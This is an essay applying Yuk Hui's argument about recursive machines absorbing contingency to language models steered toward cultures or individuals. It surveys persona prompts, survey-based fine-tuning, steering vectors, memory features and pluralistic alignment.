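# Yuk Hui's argument about recursion, applied to culturally steered and personalized language models

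## How is a language model steered toward a culture or a person?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The chat assistants ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. One model usually serves people in many countries, and researchers and companies have developed several ways to make it answer differently for different groups and individuals. Cultural steering makes a model answer as members of a chosen culture would, while personalization fits its answers to one user.

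A parent might ask a model whether a child should above all learn to follow rules or to think independently. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, wrote descriptions that steer a model toward a country's values before it answers such questions. The description for India tells the model that it is Aarav, who either gives rules and independent thought equal weight in raising a child or puts other traits, such as hard work, first. The one for Denmark tells it that it is Soren, who believes that a child needs a head start in thinking independently. Both descriptions come from survey averages, and a model that follows them should give the parent different advice for each country. An assistant with a memory feature can tailor its advice without a country description. For example, it may have notes from the parent's earlier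 chats that the child is seven and that a strict grandmother lives upstairs, and its advice will then fit that household.

*Recursivity and Contingency* (2019), by the philosopher of technology Yuk Hui, argues that modern machines take in the unexpected and use it to extend their own operation, rather than breaking when they meet it. This raises the question of whether a language model steered toward a culture or a person preserves the differences between people or turns each difference into one more setting of a single system. Hui was not writing about steerable language models, so applying his argument to them is an inference.

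### What there is to change

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, between 28 and 36 in the small models that Dang and colleagues used. Each layer recomputes the lists by multiplying and adding with a very large set of stored numbers called weights. After the last layer, the model produces a score for every possible next token. Software picks a token with a high score, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

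The weights come from training. At the start they are random. The training program shows the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token with the real one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the real token more likely. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller and deliberately chosen set of examples, starting from the weights that the earlier training produced. In ordinary use the weights stay as they are, however long a user chats. (Engineers often call the weights "parameters". Below, a parameter is a variable whose possible values the system has fixed in advance, such as "country" in a drop-down list, and the trained numbers are always weights.)

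The prompt, by contrast, is new each time. It is all the text the model receives before it answers: the user's question, the conversation so far, and usually some instructions the user does not see. Developers write these instructions, often called a "system prompt". According to OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality*, they guide an assistant's tone, level of detail and style. The model's internal activations are the lists of numbers its layers compute as it turns the prompt into an answer, and they exist only while the model runs.

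Someone who wants a model to answer differently can therefore alter its weights, its prompt or its activations.

### Persona prompts

The method that needs the fewest resources is to tell the model who it should be. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) used a template with blanks for marital status, sex, region, country, age, education and social class. They told the model to imagine being this person and to answer a survey question from that person's perspective. They also told it that others would read its choice, and that its goal was to convince them that the persona had made it. The model could return only the number of one option. They wrote every prompt in English, whatever the country, so that a model's uneven command of other languages would not affect the comparison.

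Dang and colleagues compared a basic prompt with a more detailed one. The basic prompt describes the model only as a person who was born and lives in a given country, so everything else depends on what the model learned about that country in training. The advanced prompt, the one with Aarav and Soren, draws on the World Values Survey, a long-running project in which people in dozens of countries answer the same questions about religion, family, trust and politics. For each of ten questions, the researchers computed the country's average answer, found the answer option nearest to it, and copied that option's wording into the description. They then added a common first name.

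Turning an average answer into a sentence can introduce errors. The Danish persona describes himself as "Not very happy" and the Mexican one as "Not at all happy", although Danes regularly come near the top of international happiness rankings. Reading the answer scale backwards would explain this. Whatever the cause, the error in the prompt carries over into how the model portrays a Dane.

A persona prompt only adds text before the question, and deleting that text undoes its effect. The model's weights stay fixed, and so does what it has learned about Denmark. The categories in these experiments come from the survey's designers, who decided what to ask, and the researchers, who decided which answers describe a person. A user of a chat assistant has more freedom and can type a persona that no survey has a category for, such as a Danish convert to Hinduism who grew up on a fishing boat. Whether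 the answer reflects such people at all depends on what the weights contain.

### Fine-tuning on survey answers or texts

Fine-tuning steers a model toward a culture by changing its weights. Zhang and colleagues used the answers of 20 respondents from each of 14 countries to 31 questions from the World Values Survey. They phrased each question in three ways and removed unusable entries, which left 24,324 examples. They then trained six open models, with roughly four to nine billion weights each, on a single pass through these examples. They also trained a second version of each model without the American and Australian respondents, to see how much those mainstream cultures influence the result. After training, the models matched the surveyed people better on average, but their answers differed much less from one country to another.

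*Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to steer a model toward a culture without human respondents. Xu and colleagues began with 260 questions from the World Values Survey and had Llama 3, an open model from Meta, write about 13,000 more on the same topics. The model then answered every question 19 times, once with no country in the prompt and once for each of 18 countries. They kept the cases in which naming a country changed the answer, assuming that these were the most informative about the culture, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting 62,127 examples. Naming the United States changed the fewest answers, and they interpreted this as a sign that the model's default is already American.

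The model could already produce everything in this second method's examples. Training on them makes its existing picture of Kenya or Thailand easier to call up. Answers from actual Kenyans and Thais are used only as a reference in the final test. The gain was therefore modest. The average alignment score, which measures how closely a model's answers match those of a surveyed group, rose from 66.22 to 67.29 out of 100.

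Xu and colleagues also asked whether each culture should have its own model. They fine-tuned 18 copies of a model, one per country, and compared them with a single model trained on all the countries together. The single model scored 67.29 and the separate ones 66.75. They suggest that a model learns a culture better when it also sees how that culture relates to others, and note that one model is cheaper to build and run. The gap is small, and all 18 copies started from the same Llama weights, so the experiment compares two ways of adapting one system and does not include a system that Kenyans or Thais had built to their own design.

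Other projects train models on texts from or about a culture instead of survey answers. These texts can contain assumptions and topics that no questionnaire covers. The choice of texts shapes what the model learns about the culture, as the choice of questions does with survey data. But cultural data are scarce for the cultures that models represent badly, which is partly why Xu and colleagues designed their method.

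Fine-tuning lasts, and it affects everyone who uses that copy of the model. How much of the original remains depends on the technique. Xu and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. In both experiments the questions and the list of countries also stay fixed, and a prompt must still name the country before the model answers for it. The researchers choose all of this. Xu and colleagues explicitly chose to classify cultures by geography, treating each country as a culture, and to work only in English. Users can in principle fine-tune a model themselves, and Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, count this among the ways users can exert some agency. They also call it a heavyweight intervention and observe that most users have little influence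 over how these systems are designed.

### Steering vectors

It is also possible to leave weights and prompt alone and change the activations while the model runs. The recipe starts with two sets of prompts, one written for persona A and one for an opposed persona B. The researcher runs the model on both sets, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (average activation under persona A) − (average activation under persona B)

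The result, v, is the steering vector. When the model later answers a new question, the researcher adds a multiple of v at the same layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of numbers that the layer has computed for the current text, and v is a list of the same length. α (alpha) is a single number that sets the strength of the steering, and h′ is the altered list that goes on to the next layer. Real lists have thousands of entries, but this example uses three. If h averages (2, 0, 1) under persona A and (1, 0, 3) under persona B, then v is the difference, (1, 0, −2). With α = 0.5, h = (4, 1, 1) becomes h′ = (4.5, 1, 0). A negative α steers toward persona B, and α = 0 turns the steering off.

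*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) compares this recipe with its own method. For each country, one prompt asks the model to answer as someone there who holds a value that the World Values Survey rates high, and the other as someone with the opposite values. The researchers add the difference at layer 32 of Phi-4, a Microsoft model, with α = 1.5. They suspect that one fixed direction is too blunt for a target with six attributes, which their own method adjusts for each scenario.

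Dang and colleagues derived their vectors from opposed answers rather than opposed personas. They turned survey questions into dilemmas, so instead of being asked how important religion is, for instance, the model has to support or oppose a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. The two options lie at opposite ends of an axis on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which sociologists use to place countries on one axis from traditional to secular-rational values and on another from survival to self-expression values. The model reads each dilemma once with each option, and v is the average difference in activations between the two readings over 300 dilemmas.

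No country appears in these pairs. The researchers steer the model toward a country afterward by choosing the strength of the push, α, that brings the model closest to that country's point on the map. In the version that combines the vector with the advanced persona prompt, the α for Gemma, a small Google model, was 0.06 for Denmark, 0.19 for Mexico and 0.35 for India. This makes α a parameter in the strict sense, a single scale on which each country receives a value. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that reducing culture to two axes, and treating country averages as the truth, fixes a partial view as the reference. The scale is also less precise than it looks, because a push along one axis moved the models along the other as well.

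Steering can target finer categories. *YaPO* (2026) learns its vectors by optimization instead of averaging, and covers fifteen cultural contexts in five language families, including cultures that share a language but differ subtly in norms. The same technique can steer a model toward an individual. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) describes a separate vector for each basic human value, such as security or tradition, on a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. To fit the model to a person, the researchers add the vectors for that person's values to the activations. People can differ in which values count, but the list of values is the same for everyone.

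Adding a vector requires access to a model's internals while it runs. Researchers therefore work with models whose weights are public, and most of these are far smaller than the ones behind the leading assistants. Someone who only types into ChatGPT cannot steer it this way. Only the people who build the pairs choose what each pair contrasts.

### Memory and custom instructions

Memory also works through the prompt, but the service writes part of the prompt for the user. It stores text about the user outside the model and adds what seems relevant to the prompt along with the new question. Custom instructions are simpler, because the user writes down once what the assistant should know and how it should respond. Memory, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, draws on information that develops across conversations. Depending on the plan and region, this can include past chats, saved notes,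 files, and connected apps such as Gmail.

Memory can change a model's answer without changing its weights. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement from June 2026, gives the example of a user who asks for help with a few free days in Singapore after a work trip. Without memory, ChatGPT suggests the well-known districts, the food halls and perhaps a beach resort. With memory, it has a record that the user likes wildlife photography, needs strong air conditioning and dislikes cramped seating when dining alone. It then suggests a day at the wildlife parks and restaurants with reservations, and advises against the beach resort.

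There is no questionnaire here, which is a real difference from the cultural methods. Free text has room for the strict grandmother upstairs, and nobody had to foresee her. But something still has to decide which of a person's many remarks are worth keeping. ChatGPT determines what is relevant to a response, and OpenAI determines what counts as good memory: carrying useful context forward, following the user's preferences and constraints, and staying current as time passes. The company describes an evaluation that rewards a model for using the right facts about the user. Each of these criteria concerns how well the assistant serves the user's requests. (Some research systems go further and learn a user's preferences from ratings or choices.)

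Users can correct the summary of what ChatGPT has stored, delete entries, or switch memory off. The same OpenAI help page lists limits to this control. The summary may leave out details, the sources shown under an answer may be incomplete, and the option "Don't mention this again" makes references rarer without deleting the underlying chat. OpenAI may also use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models, unless the user has turned the relevant setting off. What one person tells the assistant can then contribute to the model weights used for everyone. By default, OpenAI does not use data from business and education accounts this way.

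### Three kinds of pluralism

These methods change a model's answers but don't settle what a model should do when people disagree. Much of the field's vocabulary for that question comes from *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a roadmap for "pluralistic alignment", the effort to make AI systems serve people whose values differ. The paper defines three ways a model can be pluralistic.

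Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. For a question x, let W(x) be the set of all reasonable answers, where an answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A model is Overton-pluralistic if its response covers all of W(x). The parent from the opening case would read the argument for rules, the argument for independence, and any other reasonable answer.

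A model is steerably pluralistic if, given a question and an attribute from a specified set, its answer faithfully reflects that attribute. The attribute may be a culture, a school of thought or a single value, so a parent could ask such a model for a Danish view and get one.

Under distributional pluralism, a model should give each answer as often as the members of a population G do. If 60 percent of parents in a country put independence first, the model should put independence first in about 60 of 100 runs.

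Persona prompts and steering vectors aim mostly at the steerable kind, and so does fine-tuning when a prompt names the country. Under the definition, all three require the set of attributes A to be chosen before the steering. Sorensen and colleagues note that somebody has to decide which attributes are acceptable, that the selection can be arbitrary, and that overly broad attributes risk stereotyping people or flattening their complexity. The other two kinds also have problems. Covering all reasonable answers can create a false balance, and matching a population requires someone to decide which population a general assistant should match.

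By late 2026 the three terms had become standard, with one addition. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) survey 70 works and argue that claiming pluralism means little without also specifying whose preferences count: those of a whole population, of a country or region, or of a subgroup. In a made-up example of theirs, two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other say yes. A model that swaps these percentages gets both groups badly wrong but still matches the overall figure of 50 percent.

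By their count, 29 of the 70 works named both a kind of pluralism and a real group of people as the standard. Some of these works pursue several aims, so the 29 yield 38 entries.

| Kind of pluralism | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The zeros in the top row mean that Wu and Bodhwani found no eligible work that tries to show the range of reasonable views within a country or a subgroup. They caution that the counts describe only the work they selected, not the whole field. They treat personalization as a neighbouring problem rather than a fourth kind of pluralism, because a system can predict one user's preferences accurately and still represent a population's disagreements badly.

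### What the leading assistants offer in late 2026

Memory is now a common feature. ChatGPT has had it since April 2024, at first as a list of notes that the assistant wrote mostly when a user asked it to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that compiles memories from past chats without being asked. The June 2026 version uses that process and updates its entries over time, so that a planned trip is later recorded as a past one. OpenAI released this version first to paying users in the United States.

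Anthropic first brought memory to the Claude app for teams and companies, as an optional feature alongside "incognito" chats that are kept out of memory. According to a Syracuse University IT guide, memory reached all Claude users, free and paid, in March 2026. Claude saves details unprompted or on request, and each project has its own memory. Google instead used data it already had. In January, Woodward (2026) announced in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that users in the United States could link Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search to Gemini. Google describes the feature as optional and lets users choose which apps to connect.

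Separately, ChatGPT lets users choose a personality, either the default style or one of six others (Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical). OpenAI states that the choice changes how ChatGPT communicates but not its abilities or safety rules. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes additional menus for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji; the warmth menu offers More, Default and Less. These settings are literally parameters, but they do not describe a person.

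National versions are at an earlier stage. OpenAI's programme for partner countries offers governments a customized ChatGPT for their citizens. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) reports a pilot for students in Estonia that incorporates local curricula and teaching methods, and says the company is exploring pilots with other countries. The same document prohibits some uses of the models everywhere, including persecution and mass surveillance. In ChatGPT itself, localization may affect language and tone but not the substance or balance of the facts, and the assistant must tell users when it leaves something out for legal reasons.

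Governments may also want to influence a model's politics. In February 2026, Semafor reported that OpenAI and Abu Dhabi's G42 were discussing a fine-tuned ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates that would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content (*OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). One person who had worked on the project told Semafor that the Emirates hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The details were not yet settled.

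OpenAI's rule about facts would count against some forms of such a request, but it gives less guidance on the parent's question. Whether a child should first learn to follow rules or to think independently is not a matter of fact, and OpenAI says that locally relevant AI should reflect "cultural norms and values". A localized ChatGPT could favor either answer, or present both, without changing any facts.

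## What does Yuk Hui mean when he says that machines absorb contingency?

Yuk Hui, who studied computer science and now teaches philosophy in Rotterdam, suggests that the danger may now lie in technology that takes in whatever differs from it. Hui (2024) makes this case in "Machine and Ecology", a chapter of *Cybernetics for the 21st Century* that builds on *Recursivity and Contingency*. Critics of technology have more often accused machines of being rigid and forcing everyone into one pattern, but Hui thinks this accusation fits eighteenth-century machines better than today's. A ChatGPT that gave one parent a Danish answer and another an Indian one would be very flexible.

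Hui develops the argument across books, essays and interviews and does not number its steps. In order, they are roughly these:

1. A machine that works in a straight line from cause to effect, such as a clock, fails when something unexpected happens.
2. A recursive machine keeps returning to its own state and adjusting it. It needs the unexpected and improves by it. Machine learning works this way.
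3. Such a machine moves toward an end, which someone has given it or which it sets for itself.
4. Whatever it takes in becomes part of its own working, so taking in difference extends the system.
5. The present danger is therefore a technology that leaves nothing outside itself. The answer is technodiversity, Hui's term for a plurality of technical systems that rest on different ways of thinking.

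The contrast between clocks and recursive machines holds up well. Getting from there to an all-embracing technology takes more than Hui supplies.

### Clocks, spiders and learning machines

In *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines*, Hui (2023) asks the reader to imagine a mechanical watch. When one gear fails, the whole watch stops. Motion passes from the spring through the gears to the hands, and nothing at the hands acts back on the spring. Hui calls this linear causality. A contingency is something unforeseen that could have been otherwise, such as grit in a gear. In a machine like this, it can only cause disruption. Software can be just as brittle. A web form that requires a surname rejects the many Indonesians who have only one name.

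The media theorist Geert Lovink interviewed Hui about the book when it came out. In the published version, Lovink's *Cybernetics for the Twenty-First Century* (2019), Hui says that a contingent event may make a mechanical system collapse, whereas a recursive system needs such events to develop. The unedited version, Lovink's *On Recursivity and Contingency*, includes his remark that James Watt's steam engine already used some feedback. Two heavy balls spin with the engine. When it runs too fast, they swing outward and partly close the steam valve, and when it slows, they drop and open the valve again. The distinction between mechanical and recursive machines is therefore not simply one between old and new machines.

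A linear process runs A–B–C. Hui writes a recursive one as A–B–C–A′, where the mark on the last letter shows that the process has come back to its start and found it changed. He compares this to a spiral. His example from programming is a function that calls itself:

f(x) = f(x − 1) + a

Suppose f(0) = 0 and f(n) = f(n − 1) + 3. To compute f(4), a recursive program must first compute f(3), which requires f(2), and so on down to f(0). It then works back up, adding 3 each time, and returns 12. This example shows the returning but not the contingency, since nothing unexpected can happen in it. Hui uses "recursion" more broadly, as a general name for feedback. For example, when someone reaches for a bottle of water, the eyes register how far the hand still has to go, and the muscles correct the movement until the hand arrives.

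Feedback was the central idea of cybernetics, the science of control and communication in animals and machines that the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named in the 1940s. Wiener concluded that modern automata work in the same kind of time as living things, and that the old dispute over whether life is mechanical was badly posed. Hui partly agrees. He writes that cybernetic machines have taken on some behaviors of organisms, but that this resemblance does not make them equivalent. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui* (2026), a summary of an interview, gives his newer example, in which a clock stops when a single gear is missing, while a spider that loses two legs regains its balance and walks on.

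Hui traces the idea back to Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgment* (1790), which distinguishes two kinds of judgment. In determinative judgment, a person applies an existing rule to a case, as a customs officer does with a list of banned goods. In reflective judgment, the person has only the case and must look for a rule that makes sense of it. Hui sees reflective judgment as a forerunner of recursion because the rule comes out of the process. Similarly, a language model extracts the patterns of Danish small talk from examples, without anyone writing down the rules.

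The arithmetic of training also supports Hui's claim about the unexpected. If the model gives the real next token a probability p, the standard method penalizes it by −log p, which pushes that token's score up in proportion to 1 − p. The push is 0.01 if the model was nearly certain of the token (p = 0.99) and 0.95 if the token came as a surprise (p = 0.05). Surprising text therefore changes the model's weights far more than predictable text does.

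Hui adds that a learning machine still needs people to tell it which results are right, and he criticizes the cheap labor in developing countries that does this work. Models and automatic checkers have since taken over some of it, as in Xu and colleagues' method, where Llama produced its own training examples. People still choose what the checkers reward. Lee (2026) objects in *The Thinking Machine* that a deployed model typically answers without changing its weights, which limits when it learns.

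### What the loop is for

As Hui defines it in "Machine and Ecology", recursion moves toward a *telos* (Greek for an end or purpose), "be it predefined or auto-posited". A thermostat has a predefined end because someone sets it to 20 degrees, whereas an organism keeps itself alive without anyone giving it that task. Hui also told Lovink that the end may be closed or open. It can be an ongoing process rather than a final state. *Yuk Hui's Axio-Cosmology of the Unknown* (Erkan, 2020), a review of the 2019 book, quotes its description of a telos that is "a constant self-regulatory process".

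A language model's ends look predefined. During training it has to predict text and then produce answers that raters or checking programs approve of, and its developer picks both tasks. This fits Hui's recent emphasis, as reported by Erasmus University Rotterdam, that a machine always follows rules someone else has imposed on it. In "Machine and Ecology", however, he often has in mind systems much larger than a single machine. He names a corporation like Google, a city like London, a state like China and the whole planet as automatic systems that regulate themselves. Whether a system's ends are predefined therefore depends partly on how large a system we consider. A model on its own does not determine what counts as a good reply, but a company, together with its models and its users' data, can revise its targets as it goes along, so its end comes closer to being self-posited.

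Having an end does not seem to lead to totality. When a thermostat meets a cold draft, it turns up the heating and cancels the disturbance. Even after twenty years of this, it has not grown or learned anything, so its A′ is the same as A. A chess program that learns from its defeats does change, but it only gets better at chess.

Two further conditions would make growth likely. The system's goal must be so broad that almost anything can serve it, and the system must connect with others. Large language models meet the first condition better than any chess program, since nearly all text can be used to train them. Hui argues for the second when he describes a move from separate factory machines to technical systems that link many machines and establish recursion between them, on any scale from a local network to the planet. With both conditions, the argument supports a tendency toward growth,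 and Hui uses the phrase "totalizing tendency" with Lovink. Competitors, laws, high costs or users who leave can impede this tendency, and the idea of recursion alone doesn't tell us whether it will prevail.

### A river becomes an organ

How a system takes something in determines whether that thing's nature changes. Hui separates two relations between a living being and its surroundings. In adaptation, the living being adjusts to the resources and conditions it finds. In adoption, it selects from its surroundings and builds its own context from what it selects. He illustrates this selection with the tick, a favorite example of the biologist Jakob von Uexküll. The eyeless tick sits on a tree and does nothing until wind, warmth and the smell of butyric acid in sweat signal that a mammal is coming, and then it drops. Nothing else in the forest is part of its world. Humans go much further, because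 they use tools to change their surroundings.

*Recursivity and Contingency* has a sharper formula, quoted by Erkan, in which to adopt is to affirm what arrived by accident "and integrate it into the whole". This leaves open what happens to the whole. An immigrant who adopts a new language integrates it whether she keeps her old ends or comes to want other things because of what she can now read and whom she can now talk to.

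Hui's best example of a machine that takes in its surroundings is the Guimbal turbine, which he borrows from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who wrote about it in 1958. The turbine sits in the water together with its generator. Oil surrounds the generator, insulating it, keeping the water out and lubricating the parts. The river drives the turbine and also carries away the heat that would otherwise burn out the generator.

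The two jobs balance each other. In a simplified picture, the engine settles at a temperature above that of the river by

ΔT = Q / k

where Q is the heat the engine produces each second and k is the heat the water removes each second for every degree of difference. A stronger current turns the turbine faster, which raises Q, but it also cools better, which raises k. If both double, ΔT stays where it was. A flood that might wreck a simpler machine adds power to this one, at least up to a point, and brings the extra cooling along with it. Hui writes that the river "becomes an organ" of the technical object.

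Simondon admired this. He called the river the turbine's "associated milieu", meaning surroundings that help a machine function and stay stable, and saw a reciprocity between technology and nature. Martin Heidegger had taken a darker view of another power station, on the Rhine. He thought the dammed river had become "standing reserve", a stock of energy that people can call on at any time. Hui compares the two views without simply choosing one. He grants that the Guimbal turbine is more than exploitation, but argues that cybernetics reduces surroundings to their function in a feedback loop so that the machine can integrate them.

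The formula illustrates his complaint because it includes only the river's current and its power to cool. It leaves out the fish, the ferry, the poems about the river and the people who bathe in it, and the turbine would run equally well without them. "Reciprocity" also overstates the relation, since the engine would overheat without water but the river would flow without the engine. The turbine does give its owner a reason to keep the river flowing, but that reason covers only what the turbine uses, so the owner may well worry about a drought and not about the fish.

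The river survives, which is the most useful part of the example for thinking about steered models. A difference can persist, and even play an important role, in a system that registers only a few of its features. With Dang and colleagues' steering vectors, Denmark and India keep different values of α, the strength of the push, but this doesn't establish whether everything else about the two countries that bears on an answer also survives. Hui doesn't make this comparison.

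### What Hui means by a totalizing power

Much criticism of technology sets up opposites, such as machine and organism or nature and culture, and defends one against the other. Hui thinks cybernetics has made this approach obsolete because it describes animals, machines and societies in the same terms of information and feedback. The philosopher Hans Jonas credited it with the first unified account of reality since Aristotle. On Hui's view, critics who call machines cold and dead, or who praise holism as a remedy, therefore miss what has changed. He suggests, with a "maybe", that the danger now comes from "a non-dualistic totalizing power present in modern technology". Heidegger had already written in his notebooks around 1940 that the "organic" was itself modern technology's triumph over nature.

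Hui finds in Jean-François Lyotard the worry that a system with no opposites left to fight can use even opposition as material. In *The Postmodern Condition* (1979), Lyotard attacked the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described society as a set of systems that maintain themselves. Lyotard objected that such a theory measures everything by how well the system performs, so that people's wishes and protests matter only as far as they help or hinder its functioning. In the last chapter of *Recursivity and Contingency*, Hui takes up Lyotard's idea of the inhuman and treats it as "a possibility that transcends the system", in a phrase Erkan quotes.

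Lyotard's point might also apply to language models, though this is again an inference. Suppose a Danish user complains that a persona describes Danes as not very happy. The developers correct the persona, and the next version scores better. The complaint has worked as it should, and everyone gains. If the user instead objects that nobody should be writing a persona for Danes at all, the developers can treat the objection as poor user satisfaction and respond with a more convincing Dane. They can also drop the persona, which would address the objection itself. Hui warns about the first response, but his argument does not prove that the second is impossible.

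### Is Hegel's logic closed?

Hui turns to the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel to explain why cybernetics tends toward totality. In Hegel's logic, thought develops through contradiction, and it comes to know itself by going out to what it is not and bringing that back. The Hegelian and cybernetician Gotthard Günther thought that cybernetics realized this logic in technology. Hui follows him and writes that cybernetic thinking aims "to absorb the other into itself".

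Frisch's bachelor's thesis, *Hegel and AGI* (2022), reconstructs the argument in detail. A person gains certainty about herself partly by seeing herself through someone else's eyes, and the other's view then becomes part of her self-knowledge. On Hui's reading, Hegel treats nature the same way. Nature looks random and external, but thought discovers reasons in it and turns it into a stage of thought's own development, until nothing remains outside. Frisch reports two definitions that Hui relies on. A system is closed if it exchanges no information with its environment, and totalized if it has its own rules of growth and rhythms of development.

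Other philosophers read Hegel differently. Frisch cites Karen Ng, whose *Hegel's Concept of Life* (2020) gives life a constitutive role in Hegel's system, and takes from Ng a logic that opens things up and affirms life. If thought depends on life in this way, it can't treat nature as a completed stage. It would have to keep returning to something it did not make, and could learn something new each time.

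Hui's argument about machines does not depend on settling this disagreement. A learning machine is plainly not closed in the sense Frisch reports, that of a system its environment never modifies. Data change it, as survey answers changed the weights of Zhang and colleagues' models. If recursive machines improve by meeting the unexpected, as Hui says, their environment must modify them. The data do not change the rule by which training scores the model, which stays fixed unless the people in charge rewrite it. So if any part of the system is closed, it is the goal, and even that would be open if a company let Kenyan critics rewrite its scoring rule.

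The dispute over Hegel matters more for Hui's hope of an open recursion than for his warning. Hui argues that Hegel built the great model of recursive thought and that this model closes in on itself. If so, an open recursion has to come from elsewhere, but if Ng is right, the tradition Hui criticizes already contains one.

### Technodiversity, and other forms of recursion

Hui still sees a place for recursion. "I do not argue that we abandon cybernetics," he told Lovink, only that people should recognize its limits and its potential. In his introduction to the 2024 anthology, he calls for a new recursive way of knowing and draws on the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. Bateson described the loop that traps an alcoholic, in which each glass becomes a reason for the next until a serious illness or a car accident breaks the circle. Hui thinks modern societies have the same relation to progress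 and, like the drinker, need a different loop.

Hui's plainest example of lost technodiversity is the pesticide. A pesticide kills a certain species of insect wherever farmers spray it, because its makers relied on chemical and biological analysis and did not consider location. The same product can then cause different disasters in different environments. Earlier farmers fought insects with whatever their region provided, so their methods varied by place. Hui concedes that pesticides work better in the short term, but he objects that a single effective solution displaced many local ones before anyone knew its long-term effects.

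This kind of diversity goes deeper than what companies usually mean by localization. In *For a Planetary Thinking*, Hui (2020) objects that multiculturalism separates culture from technology, so that culture consists of rituals, customs and cuisines while everyone shares the same supposedly neutral machines. He wants people to create diversity as well as protect what exists, and he expects new thought to come from the incompatibility between traditions. He applied the same standard in 2019, when the United States was restricting the Chinese company Huawei, by asking Lovink whether Huawei would develop its own operating system or just "another version of Android coded in Chinese". New code alone might not satisfy him, because a phone with an entirely independent system can still have the same app store, endless feed and business model.

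It is harder to say what would satisfy Hui, because he gives few strong positive examples. He uses the word cosmotechnics for the way a culture joins its moral order and its picture of the cosmos through technical activity, and he insists that he means more than different techniques of knitting or dyeing. To show how place shapes thought, he cites the Japanese philosopher Tetsurō Watsuji, who held that monsoon climates produce easy-going personalities and that people in Southeast Asia don't have to work very hard to live. This is the same sort of generalization that makes a survey persona unreliable, and it has less data behind it. Hui does say that locality should not mean nationalism or ethnocentrism, but that disclaimer is not enough to keep Watsuji's categories from becoming stereotypes.

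Making a technology local does not make it benign. Hui's introduction lists places where scientists adapted cybernetics to local problems, including Chile, with its Cybersyn project, and China, whose one-child policy he describes as implicitly an application of cybernetics. One could reply on Hui's behalf that the Chinese planners adapted a universal science and never invented a different one. That may be true, but it also shows that technodiversity is a demanding standard, which few existing systems would meet.

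### What *Kant Machine* adds

In *Kant Machine*, Hui (2026) asks what an intelligent machine would be, whether machines can be moral, and whether an algorithm for perpetual peace exists. Lee reports that the book calls recursivity the "soul" of generative AI. Hui therefore extends his 2019 argument to systems that include language models, and only its application to culturally steered and personalized models is an inference.

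The book devotes a section to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. Lee credits Hui with the point that alignment cannot neutrally encode universally shared values, because people contest them. Erasmus University Rotterdam's summary states more bluntly that Hui considers alignment the wrong question, partly because norms differ between cultures and within a single country.

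Cultural steering, which gives each country a model with its own norms, does not solve this problem. Hui's remark about disagreement within a country implies that someone would still have to decide which Danes the Danish model follows. His second objection would apply even if steering improved. For Kant, moral autonomy means giving oneself laws on the basis of reason. Roome's *Book Review* (2026) explains how Hui turns this idea into a test. The computer scientist Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether it could imitate a human in conversation. Hui rejects a moral version of that test and proposes asking whether a machine can legislate for itself. An alignment score rewards a match with surveyed people, so it tests imitation, and a model could score 100 without judging anything.

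Many users wouldn't mind if a model lacked moral autonomy, because someone who asks how Danish parents see an issue only needs an accurate answer. Hui's objection has more force when people let the model decide for them. He thinks people can't outsource judgment, including to chatbots that tell them what they want to hear.

*Kant Machine* also contains the clearest example of a recursion that Hui likes. In its last part, he rejects a superintelligence that calculates peace from above. In Lee's summary, peace develops through conflict, negotiation, hospitality, law and trade, and political order has to keep returning to its principles and revising them. Roome quotes the line "conflicts are necessary, but wars are not unavoidable". The parties in this loop remain separate and can change the terms on which they meet. Even for Hui, then, a process can return to itself without taking everything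 over, which confirms that the move from one to the other requires extra assumptions.

Roome, writing from practical theology, finds the book's picture of moral life formal and solitary. In it, moral reasoning happens inside one mind, and the communities where people acquire judgment hardly appear. This makes the book harder to apply to cultures, whose standards people work out together over a long time.

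### Where the application goes beyond Hui

*Recursivity and Contingency* appeared three years before ChatGPT. The 2023 essay discusses ChatGPT as a single kind of machine and mentions no versions for particular countries or users. None of the nine section titles in *Kant Machine* refers to localized or personalized models. The closest passages are the remark about Android and a description in the 2019 book, quoted by Erkan, of algorithms that integrate "all the data of its user" and keep updating them. "Machine and Ecology" also has a short passage on forms of control that treat each person as an individual, but it concerns government and data, not assistants.

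Applying the argument to steered models puts a culture or a person in the place of the river that drives the turbine. Unlike a river, Kenyans can read a model's design and object to it. They can refuse the model, sue its maker, lobby for another scoring rule or train a competitor. A culture therefore has ways of staying independent that a river lacks, and it has more to lose if people stop using them.

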